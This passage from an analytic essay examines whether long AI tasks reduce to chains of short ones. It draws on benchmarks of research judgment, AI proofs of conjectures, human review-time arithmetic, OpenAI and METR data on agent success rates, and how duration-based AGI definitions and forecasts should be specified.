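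Other tests ask models to choose among research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above that. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents proposed and ranked 415 experiments. Their first choices did better than random picks at matching the experiment that auditors valued most, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first.

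It is less clear which part of the choice AI models struggle with. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares over 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers that people later published, suggests the opposite for AI research. The agents had less trouble finding the directions a field would take than the concrete approaches, where their proposals matched human ideas at only 18% of the rate that people's did.

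*IdeaTaste* also found a limit to adding more agents, with groups up to 17 times larger leveling off well below the human rate. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts such a plateau. However, similarity to later human papers is an imperfect measure of quality, because an agent would get no credit for a good idea that no person had thought of.

### Proofs of famous conjectures

Cotra's candidate for a task that intrinsically takes a year was a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture. AI has since proved several famous conjectures. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof to October 18 and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, to the following day. A proof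 of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came in November.

In 2023 Byrnes gave people building new fields of mathematics as an example comparable to his lidar example. The new proofs count against the view that AI can't do original research without months of human-style learning. They are weaker evidence about building a new field, where nobody supplies the statement to prove. A mathematician has to decide which objects are worth defining and which questions to ask about them, and the tests of research judgment suggest AI is weaker at this.

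Whether the proofs count for or against the reduction claim depends on how the work was organized, which these dates don't show. The work could have been one long line of reasoning, many parallel attempts, a chain of lemmas (smaller results that together imply the theorem) or some mixture.

If one agent found the proof in a single long line of reasoning, it presumably learned from its failed attempts and kept track of the whole problem. Its success would then show that AI can do long tasks, but not that long tasks can be split into short ones.

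Parallel attempts would show that cheap labor can replace reliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct proof, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one and five thousand give more than 99%. Lean can then pick out a correct proof from thousands of wrong ones. But the successful attempt still has to contain the whole proof, so making more attempts doesn't shorten the longest piece of work.

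Dividing a proof into a chain of lemmas does shorten its longest piece. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and a session has a 1% chance of proving any one of them. A single session would prove all five about once in ten billion attempts. If different sessions can prove them separately, and a checker confirms each one, the whole proof takes about 500 sessions on average. The clicking dials in Simon's example help the locksmith in the same way.

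The calculation assumes that somebody knows which five lemmas to prove. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will be useful. A mathematician may spend most of the year finding the right lemmas. If one agent had to find them all in one long session, the decomposed horizon would still be long, even if hundreds of short sessions did the rest.

The Lean version doesn't settle this. Any formal proof consists of small steps that a computer can check separately, no matter how the proof was found. It would be more informative to know the length of the longest session whose reasoning the final proof depended on, and what that session had received from earlier ones.

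A year of a mathematician's time may also correspond to much less than a year of new work for a model, because the mathematician spends part of that year learning techniques from neighboring fields that the model already knows from its training. The compiler agents had a similar advantage, since they knew the standard design of a compiler. But nobody had written a proof of local smoothing to learn from, so at least some of the work of proving it was new.

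### How the properties line up

The table gives a rough classification of the main examples. Several of the entries are judgment calls, especially in the column on splitting.

| Task | Hard to split? | Hard to check? | Needs new ideas? | How AI has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a C compiler | No | No | No | Mostly succeeded |
| Choosing experiments in TasteVal | Not into design and coding | No | Not very new ones | Better than experts |
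| Matching SDPO | Unclear | No, but tests are slow and noisy | Yes | Mostly failed |
| Proving local smoothing | Unclear | No, once a proof exists | Yes | Succeeded |
| Answering the questions of two unpublished papers | Probably | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Designing a useful AI evaluation | Unclear | Yes | Somewhat | Mostly failed |

The need for new ideas doesn't seem to be a barrier in itself, because AI proved local smoothing even though it failed to match SDPO. One likely reason for the difference is that training methods are harder to test than steps in a proof. An agent can check a proof step by thinking about it and get an exact answer, while trying each idea for a training method used up part of the 3,000 GPU-hours and gave a noisy result. The models that worked on the mathematics may also have been stronger or had much larger budgets.

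Difficulty of checking fits the pattern better. AI did badly on both tasks that are hard to check, and when TasteVal hid the scores, the same models were about half as efficient on the same tasks. The TasteVal comparison involved only four tasks, but it is cleaner than any comparison between different projects.

There is much less evidence about splitting up long work. TasteVal tried only one way of dividing the work, on tasks that last at most five days. Kanke compared agents working alone with teams, and the teams cost more without clearly proposing better experiments. None of these studies compared a worker who stayed with a problem for months to a series of newcomers who worked on it in turn.

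Another of Byrnes's examples suggests how to test this. He imagined giving a good tinkerer a very strange machine, unlike anything on the internet. The person takes it apart, puts it back together and changes one part at a time for weeks or months, until they can answer questions about it and suggest improvements after a second's thought.

Using a simulated machine would make this test affordable. One agent could keep the full record of its experiments for as long as its context allowed. Other agents, with the same total budget, would restart every hour with only their predecessors' notes. The experimenters would know how the machine works, so they could grade every answer automatically. If the restarted agents did as well as the first on questions nobody had anticipated, the notes would have been enough to pass on the understanding. If they did much worse, that would support Byrnes's view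 with evidence that doesn't depend on how hard research is to check.

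## Humans who plan, check and repair between steps

A person who follows a project from beginning to end can keep the understanding that a series of new sessions loses. At checkpoints, they use it to review the work and correct or redirect it before the next session builds on it.

The compiler and Bun projects both depended on this kind of human help. For example, Carlini found a way to split up the Linux kernel, and Sumner corrected his agents' instructions. People can also supply unwritten context, such as which of two conflicting requirements the client would give up. If an agent can't do part of the task, a person can do it instead.

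A month-long project finished this way is a joint result of the person and the AI. Counting hours doesn't measure how much each contributed, because a suggestion that takes the person an hour may save the AI a week. An employer can still use the person's hours to judge whether the arrangement is worthwhile. If the person spends most of the month checking and repairing the AI's work, the employer gains little from using the AI.

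### The human time a chain needs

Suppose a person reviews every piece and redoes the ones that failed. Then

human time = N × (r + f × R),

where N is the number of pieces, r is the time to review one, f is the share that fail and R is the time to repair a failure.

Take a project of 160 hours, about a working month, cut into 40 four-hour pieces. Reviewing a piece takes half an hour, and redoing a failed one takes the full four hours. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks of two to four hours that its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. At that rate the person spends

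40 × (0.5 + 0.54 × 4) ≈ 106 hours,

and saves only about a third of the month.

| Pieces the AI gets right | Hours of review | Hours of repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| 46% | 20 | 86 | 106 |
| 80% | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| 95% | 20 | 8 | 28 |

If the AI gets fewer than one piece in eight right, the person would be faster working alone. Even if the AI never failed, the person would still have 20 hours of review to do, unless automatic checkers could do some of it.

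These figures leave out planning time, which is rarely zero. If planning takes a third of the 160 hours, as Brooks recommended, and the person does all of it, about 27 four-hour pieces remain. At 80% success, the person then spends 88 hours instead of 52.

They also assume that the person notices every failure. If a reviewer misses one failure in ten, then at 80% success each piece has a 2% chance of containing an unnoticed failure, and the chance that all 40 pieces avoid one is only 45%. OpenAI had this kind of problem in October, when it released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it.

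In another respect, the formula is too pessimistic, because a person doesn't have to redo every failed piece. If half of the failures at 46% success need only half an hour of advice each, the total falls from 106 hours to about 69. The person could also ask the agent to try again. If every new attempt had the same 46% chance of success, the project would take about 43 hours of review and no repairs. Retries probably won't do that well, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks.

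As AI improves, the failure rate f falls, but the repair time R may rise. In a January 2026 note, a main contributor to METR's time-horizon study warns that an AI which needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labor. Suppose success rises from 46% to 73%, which halves the failure rate. If a repair still takes four hours, the person's total falls from 106 hours to 63. If the remaining failures take six hours each, it falls only to 85, and if they take eight, it stays at 106.

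A repair can easily take longer than the piece itself would have taken, because the fault may have spread to other pieces and the person has to understand agent-written code before changing it. The METR author would measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves to work out the real saving. The formula leaves out prompting and waiting.

### OpenAI's figures on its own researchers

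*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) present OpenAI's data on how its research staff work with coding agents. They are unusually relevant here because they cover work that people needed done, not tasks written for a test.

For the September account, OpenAI had an AI agent classify whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked them to do. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The success rates may therefore describe easily checked work better than other work.

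Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. On tasks of this length, agents and researchers together succeeded at least twice as often as agents alone.

The November account used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

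| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not be the whole explanation. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents succeed at 70% of easier tasks and 20% of harder ones in both months. If easier tasks grew from 6% to 52% of those delegated, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

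A shift that extreme seems unlikely. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. The September account found that researchers gave agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. If they also chose harder tasks within each group, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

Agents' success rates vary widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The person in the example would spend about 54 hours on a project made up entirely of the first kind of work, and about 140 hours on one made up entirely of the second. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular project, which may consist mostly of work that agents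 do badly.

### What the researchers still do

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. In the September data, very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI described its system as a research intern, meaning that it can carry out tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, when people define them well and direct the work.

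*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as still maintaining in November that "humans are still central to AI development". Researchers interviewed at the company criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's own agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Choosing the direction may therefore not remain a human job for long, although the evidence is a few interviews at one company.

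Scientists elsewhere also stay involved in work they hand over to AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of requests, asking for clarification, checks or revisions. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. Follow-ups take the scientist's time, though they don't always mean the first answer was wrong.

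Review can become the bottleneck when there are many agents. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In the example above, a person needs 1.3 hours per piece at 80% success, so they get through about six pieces a day however many agents are running.

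In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a survey of over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output.

### Measuring the saving directly

An experiment can measure human time without estimating each term in the formula. METR first tried this by comparing developers who used AI with developers who didn't. Using data from early 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower.

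METR began a second experiment that August, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Their absence probably made the measured benefit too small, since they were the people who gained most from AI. METR also couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a developer was running several agents at once.

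METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design. METR gave every participant eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had to work without AI, and because the total human time was fixed, METR didn't need to time separate tasks.

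Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that a better model can save human time on such a task, but it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI. The task was also easy to check, because anyone can measure how long a script takes to run. On a month-long project with unclear goals, people might spend much more of their time deciding what to do, and a better model might save a smaller share of their time.

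Estimated speed-ups from AI are usually smaller for whole jobs than for the tasks that suit AI best. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that people can do many engineering and research tasks in a third to a tenth of the time, but estimates that the overall gain in engineering is equivalent to people working about 1.6 times as fast. The two figures are compatible. If half of an engineer's work takes a fifth of the time and the other half is unchanged, the whole job takes 60% as long, a speed-up of about 1.7.

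A survey in OpenAI's November account suggests a similar figure. The median respondent, out of 101, would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If that is the most they would give up, they think the remaining 60% with agents could do as much work as the full team without agents, which is also a 1.7-fold gain. But people's guesses about their own productivity are not very reliable, and the second METR experiment can't confirm them.

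### Why workplace horizons are shorter than benchmark ones

Agents complete fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, which is surprising if they have a 50% horizon of a work week on METR's suite. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who had already argued against a sudden takeoff in AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), thinks the workplace figures are the better guide. He argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to grade them, whereas real work is messier.

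The ratios of 133 and 177 that Naam calculated for September compare OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with an estimate for the best model available. When Naam instead uses the benchmark estimate for the same model, the ratios at 80% success are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

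OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Suppose that the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale. Fitting METR's kind of logistic curve to the two success rates for each month gives:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are very uncertain, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. But they are close to Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes, and they also grew slowly. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's suite.

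The two horizons can diverge because the curve flattened. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, while in October it reduced them by only 37%. Agents got much better at long tasks, but they may still fail at many short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request or missing context. More sessions wouldn't fix these failures, but a person who knows what the request meant often could.

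Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the gap look larger than it does at 50%, where METR's horizon of about 40 hours is roughly 18 times the October figure. That is still a very large difference, and METR's suite probably does overstate how well agents handle ordinary work.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, may not be the best basis for the comparison. Naam estimates METR horizons from ECI scores, so errors in that conversion could distort the ratios. But the 18-fold gap doesn't depend on ECI, so the objection casts more doubt on the gap's size than on its existence.

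Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own assessment, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This measure differs from OpenAI's and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is less useful than it could have been, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A lead for Anthropic could explain why the best model anywhere does better than OpenAI's agents, but it wouldn't explain a 33-fold gap between two estimates for the same model.

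The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, such as solving a problem that has no solution or finding a bug that doesn't exist. If at least a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have a success rate of at most 80% at every task length. METR's suite avoids most such tasks because it bases its task times mainly on people's successful attempts.

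If 30% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same fit would give an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes on the rest, nearly five times the horizon on the full set. That would explain part of the 33-fold gap, but not most of it. The 50% horizon would rise to 5.7 hours, a seventh of METR's 40 hours.

AI agents also fall short of professionals on most whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark first appeared. Better scaffolds for the newer models explain part of this rapid increase. A client who delegated all of these projects would still have to get most of them repaired or redone.

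If an AI has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and METR's curve has a steepness of b = 1, the AI would get 91% of the month-long project's four-hour pieces right, and the person would spend about 35 hours on review and repair. If the AI got only 46% right, the rate OpenAI measured in its own offices, the person would spend three times as long.

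## What the answer does to definitions of AGI by task duration

On a scale like Ngo's, 1-week, 1-month and 1-year AGI are separate milestones, and a forecaster can read a date for each off METR's trend. This works only if a long task is harder than the short tasks that make it up. If every long project is a chain of two-week jobs, an AI that masters two-week jobs reaches all the later milestones at once.

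### How a reduction bends the timeline

For illustration, assume a 50% horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. The time until the horizon reaches T hours is then

3.6 × log2(T / 40) months.

Assume also that every longer task splits into pieces of at most 80 hours, including the planning and the joining.

| Task length | If tasks don't reduce | If everything splits into 80-hour pieces |
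|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 4 months | 4 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 4 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 4 months |

The dates in the table are not forecasts. If the 40 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, as it could be, every date moves by about four months. Smaller corrections have little effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing an error in how METR fitted its curves cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would move the dates by about five weeks. The growth rate matters much more. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extrapolated the older, slower trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. By comparison, seven months from METR's November update is mid-2027.

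Even a partial reduction makes the forecast dates much earlier, because T in the formula becomes the length of the longest piece. If the longest piece of a year-long project is two months of planning (330 hours), like the one Cotra imagined, AI could do the project after 11 months instead of 20.

In 2025, Epoch AI dismissed as absurd the argument that an AI able to do every one-second task could automate the whole economy. It reasoned that splitting work that finely makes each piece depend on a great deal of context and makes it hard to tell which piece caused a failure.

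The right-hand column of the table also assumes that something catches failures. An AI with an 80-hour horizon fails at half of all 80-hour pieces, and a working year contains 25 such pieces. If the AI retries every piece that a checker rejects, and each retry has the same chance of success, the checker has to catch about 97% of failures for the whole project to have a 50% chance of success.

Without a checker, splitting gains nothing. Take METR's curve with b = 1 and an AI with horizon h. If the AI does a project as n equal pieces and all of them have to succeed, the longest project it completes half the time takes

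n × h × (2^(1/n) − 1)

hours. This is h for a single piece and about 0.7h for 25 pieces, so splitting slightly shortens the horizon. The early dates therefore belong to a model together with its scaffold and its checker.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog predicted that the horizon for well-specified tasks on METR's chart would "go vertical" once a managing program could cut any project into pieces that the AI can do. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that most tasks split into eight-hour pieces.

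METR's horizons passed eight hours early in 2026, and growth then sped up, but the curve did not become vertical. In March, Cotra guessed that agents would reach a horizon of over 100 hours on tasks like METR's by the end of the year. The November figure was about 40 hours, although the new suite had more open-ended tasks. These figures are only weak evidence against a reduction, because METR avoids tasks that are trivial to split into shorter ones. A 50% horizon of eight hours is also far from mastery of eight-hour tasks. With b = 1, an AI needs a 50% horizon of 72 hours to succeed at 90% of eight-hour tasks, which is still about three months away on the assumed trend.

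### Dating long tasks too late or too early

If a model can do long tasks only with a scaffold, someone who measures the bare model will date that ability too late. METR's agents do have scaffolds, but a simple scaffold can cause the same error. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Even at the current doubling time, a forecaster would have expected one-month tasks to become feasible around April 2027. But Carlini's agents had already used the same model to write the C compiler, which was at least a month's work by every estimate.

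The opposite error would have been to use the compiler as the standard for month-long work and announce in February 2026 that AI could do such work. The compiler splits into short tasks unusually easily. Later that year, research agents still failed at questions that took human authors months, and OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

Greenblatt's estimates suggest how far apart the dates can be. In his Redwood Research post, horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on the suite. Horizons on the easily checked tasks are therefore 40 to 60 times longer than on the company tasks, a difference of 19 to 21 months of progress at the assumed rate. If horizons on company tasks are closer to 18 times shorter than on METR's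 suite, as OpenAI's October data imply, the difference is about two and a half years.

The choice of subject can matter even more. Epoch AI cites Tamay Besiroglu's observation that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. In the spring of 2025, the best systems had a horizon of one to two hours on METR's tasks but completed only a little over 40% of simple computer-use tasks that took people about two minutes.

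Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on tidy ones. If that continues, a forecaster who tests on unusually tidy tasks will predict dates that are too early by a roughly constant number of months. The OpenAI data are less reassuring, because the horizon grew more slowly in them than in METR's data.

Both errors can affect the same measurement, since a benchmark can combine a simple scaffold with easily checked tasks. They then partly cancel, but they may differ in size.

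### In defense of t-AGI

These problems affect Ngo's definition less than they affect the forecasts. In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo wrote that the whole point was to compare what AIs can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. A scaffold that runs a thousand sessions is part of the system. If the model and scaffold together beat most experts who have a month, they are a 1-month AGI, even if no session does more than an hour's work. It would be a mistake to call the model a 1-hour AGI and then assume that longer durations will follow from the trend.

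The requirement to beat experts on *most cognitive tasks* also rules out an AI that succeeds only on work that can be split into short tasks. Ngo's month-long tasks include founding a startup and supervising large projects, so the agents that wrote the compiler are far from qualifying.

How much protection this gives depends on what "most" means. Suppose 60% of month-long tasks split into 80-hour pieces. An AI that handles those pieces, with a good scaffold, could beat experts on a majority of month-long tasks while failing every task that doesn't split. Weighting tasks by hours or wages instead of counting them could change whether the AI meets the definition. No census of month-long tasks exists that would settle this.

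If long tasks reduced completely to chains of short ones, every 80-hour AGI would also be a 1-year AGI, so the upper part of the scale would be redundant, though not wrong. Ngo already stops the scale at about a year for a similar reason. One commenter objected that people can take more than a year to gain expertise, for example to learn higher mathematics from scratch or become a surgeon. An AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave work for people. The objection seems right for any AI that depends on its training for expertise, and a longer chain of sessions wouldn't obviously help it gain more.

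In the same discussion, Byrnes doubted that unlimited time would help an AI much. If GPT-4 couldn't answer a question about string theory in five minutes, he thought, it probably couldn't in a thousand years. An AI that could keep figuring out more in any subject for as long as it ran would be very unlike the language models of 2023. Agents in 2026 do keep making progress as they run when they work on software with good tests, so letting an AI take any amount of time now makes a real difference to what counts as a t-AGI.

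Ngo accepted that month-long tasks wouldn't all become feasible at the same time, but he predicted that they would become feasible closer together than people would expect without his framework. Fast progress makes this prediction more likely to hold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 50-fold difference in horizon between two kinds of work takes about 20 months to close, compared with more than three years at the earlier rate of seven months per doubling.

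### What a dated claim must specify

"1-month AGI by 2028" could describe very different systems. To make it testable, a forecaster has to specify several things that Ngo deliberately left open.

The scaffold comes first because it determines what the system can keep from one session to the next. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes task length from the size of a model's context window and from a system's long-term memory. It also distinguishes systems that work within one context window, systems that use a scaffold to exceed it during one task, and systems that keep information across tasks. Only the last kind could get better at a job over a year of separate assignments.

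A definition of AGI by task duration also needs a labor budget. Ngo suggested measuring the fraction of the world's computing power a system needs, and expected it to be negligible for almost any task the system can do at all. Greenblatt's limit is much stricter, because the system can cost no more than a person would. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the compiler's $20,000 is a tenth of the cost of a 2,000-hour project but more than the cost of a 170-hour one, and estimates of the project's length cover that whole range. The compiler could therefore pass or fail Greenblatt's test depending on the estimate, although it would easily pass Ngo's.

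A definition by task duration also needs a rule about human help. A strict rule would allow only the initial instructions. A looser one could allow the feedback an employee gets from a manager, as long as the forecaster counts the manager's hours. The strict rule would disqualify the compiler agents, or at least their work on the Linux kernel, because it was Carlini's idea to use GCC to divide up the kernel.

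The mix of tasks should include work that is hard to split into shorter tasks and work that is hard to check, and the forecaster should state the proportions. The forecaster also has to say what the human competitors already know. Byrnes suggested starting them with only the knowledge that is widely available on the internet. Otherwise the physicist Edward Witten could win in one second on string theory, using intuitions built up over many years.

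The date when agents meet a definition of AGI based on task duration can shift by about a year depending on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates fit the contractors' times. A month of a maintainer's work would then count as 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, and agents would reach it 8 to 15 months after they reached a month of a contractor's work.

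Finally, the required success rate greatly affects when an AI would meet the definition. With b = 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of only 24 minutes, and raising its 99% horizon to 40 hours would take two more years on the assumed trend. Experts don't succeed 99% of the time either, so a fair comparison would use their actual success rate on the same tasks, which Epoch AI notes is hard to measure. METR's human testers succeeded at only about half of the one-hour tasks, partly because some lacked the expertise and others gave up.

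### Comparing the proposed repairs

One could replace solo time, the time an expert needs alone, with a better measure of difficulty instead of adding conditions to t-AGI. The table compares solo time with the decomposed horizon (the shortest stint per worker that would still let a relay finish the task) and team time (the calendar time a large team needs). Both projects in the table take one engineer a month. The other hours are invented, and the waiting times assume that a 40-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, applies to all three measures.

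| Measure | Translating independent modules | Redesigning a tangled system |
|---|---|---|
| Solo time | 167 hours: 7 months away | 167 hours: 7 months away |
| Team time | 30 hours: feasible now | 140 hours: 7 months away |
| Decomposed horizon | 8 hours: feasible now | 120 hours: 6 months away |

The projects are equally hard when measured by solo time but differ on the other two measures. Treating the horizons as interchangeable is reasonable for short tasks, where team time and solo time are similar, but doubtful for long ones.

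Greenblatt would give an AI a decomposed horizon of one week if it had a 50% chance of matching a relay of people who each work for a week. For a one-year project, his cap on total labor allows 5,000 people. He thinks the decomposed horizon corresponds closely to how people use AI, since scaffolds already split up most large tasks.

This is why he considers a one-week decomposed horizon much more important than an ordinary one. An AI with a decomposed horizon of a week could succeed half of the time at any project that those 5,000 people could finish, whereas an ordinary horizon of a week implies little about year-long projects. METR's 40-hour figure is an ordinary horizon, so it doesn't show that AI has reached a decomposed horizon of a week.

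The decomposed horizon is hard to measure because someone would have to pay for large relays of people. Greenblatt also expects this measure to make real-world effects harder to predict, because nobody knows how much of the work that matters could still be done if it were split up so heavily.

Team time is easier to observe, because companies already know how long their projects took. It also fits Ngo's (t,n)-AGI scale for groups, where team time is roughly the t that a task needs when n is large. But it overstates how hard strictly sequential work is for a relay.

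Greenblatt's simpler alternative is to keep the ordinary horizon and report it separately for different kinds of task. This needs no relays and makes no assumption about how well work can be split up. But someone has to choose the kinds before seeing the results, or they could always find one where AI looks impressive.

The kinds should also describe work as it occurs in practice. Epoch AI uses email as an example. An AI can draft a reply in seconds, but the right reply may depend on a conversation it has no access to or on whether the recipient wants the job on offer. A benchmark that supplied all this context would measure a different task.

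Separate horizons seem the most useful fix for forecasting at the moment, mainly because researchers can measure them. The decomposed horizon better explains why an AI with a short horizon might complete a very long project.

The choice may affect the dates less than one would expect. Christiano said in April that his overall numbers didn't differ much from Greenblatt's. Even on a more conservative extrapolation, he expected AI to strictly outperform people on virtual projects within about two to four years. In the Redwood Research version of his post, Greenblatt raised his estimates for easily checked tasks, but the same update only about doubled his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%.

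### Long tasks from training on short ones

A model trained mostly on short tasks might turn out to handle longer ones without chaining sessions. The ability to do long tasks that can't be split into short ones could then also arrive early, which a reduction to short tasks can't explain.

Before today's agents existed, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked out what it would cost if this failed. TAI is transformative AI, which in that report means AI able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. The formula for the computation needed to train it is

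F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation a model uses per second of its own experience, and K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model with P parameters needs. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether one version of the model is better than another. Feedback comes almost immediately when the task is predicting the next word, but might take years when the task is running a company.

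Cotra's example is training a fairly small model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. With an effective horizon of one hour, this would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. The same formula gives about $3 million for one minute and about $33 billion for 167 hours.

Cotra's median estimates for training transformative AI were 10^31 operations with short horizons (seconds to minutes), 3 × 10^34 with medium ones (minutes to days) and 10^38 with long ones (hours to decades). The main argument for long horizons was that such an AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution presumably selected for that ability over lifetimes of months or years, so training might need feedback over similar periods.

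Cotra also gave reasons to expect a shorter horizon. One, close to the reduction claim, was that a model could learn short steps of reasoning, a slower process could chain many of them, and developers could then train the model to produce the final answer directly. Another was that the long-term part of a task might be simple or unimportant. Games of Dota take about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program played strongly with a training horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent short-term fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

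In this model, the effective horizon depends heavily on the mix of training data. For example, the timescales might run from one second to about 32 years, each ten times as long as the last, with each one getting a share q of the data left over by the shorter ones. The effective horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 80% and 4.4 years if q is 20%. Cotra called effective horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimates and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

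Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expected much more from training on short tasks. In a comment on Ngo's post, he estimated that the computation needed was around 10^29 operations, and thought that Cotra, Christiano and Shah had something like 10^36 in mind. His estimate was lower because he thought developers could train mostly on shorter tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones.

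This gave Kokotajlo a different timeline from Ngo, who had roughly guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double every 5.4 months. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought that once AI was good at all tasks of 2,000 seconds (about half an hour), it would generalize quickly to much longer ones and speed up AI research.

METR's doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to 3.6, as Kokotajlo's view would predict. But METR's tasks are mostly software, whereas his claim was about nearly all intellectual tasks. AI's help with research could also have caused this acceleration, without any unusual generalization from short tasks to long ones.

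*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length more directly, using tasks that had the same rules and kind of reasoning but differed in how many actions a solution took. Increasing length alone made training unstable. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong and make it harder to work out which earlier actions led to success or failure.

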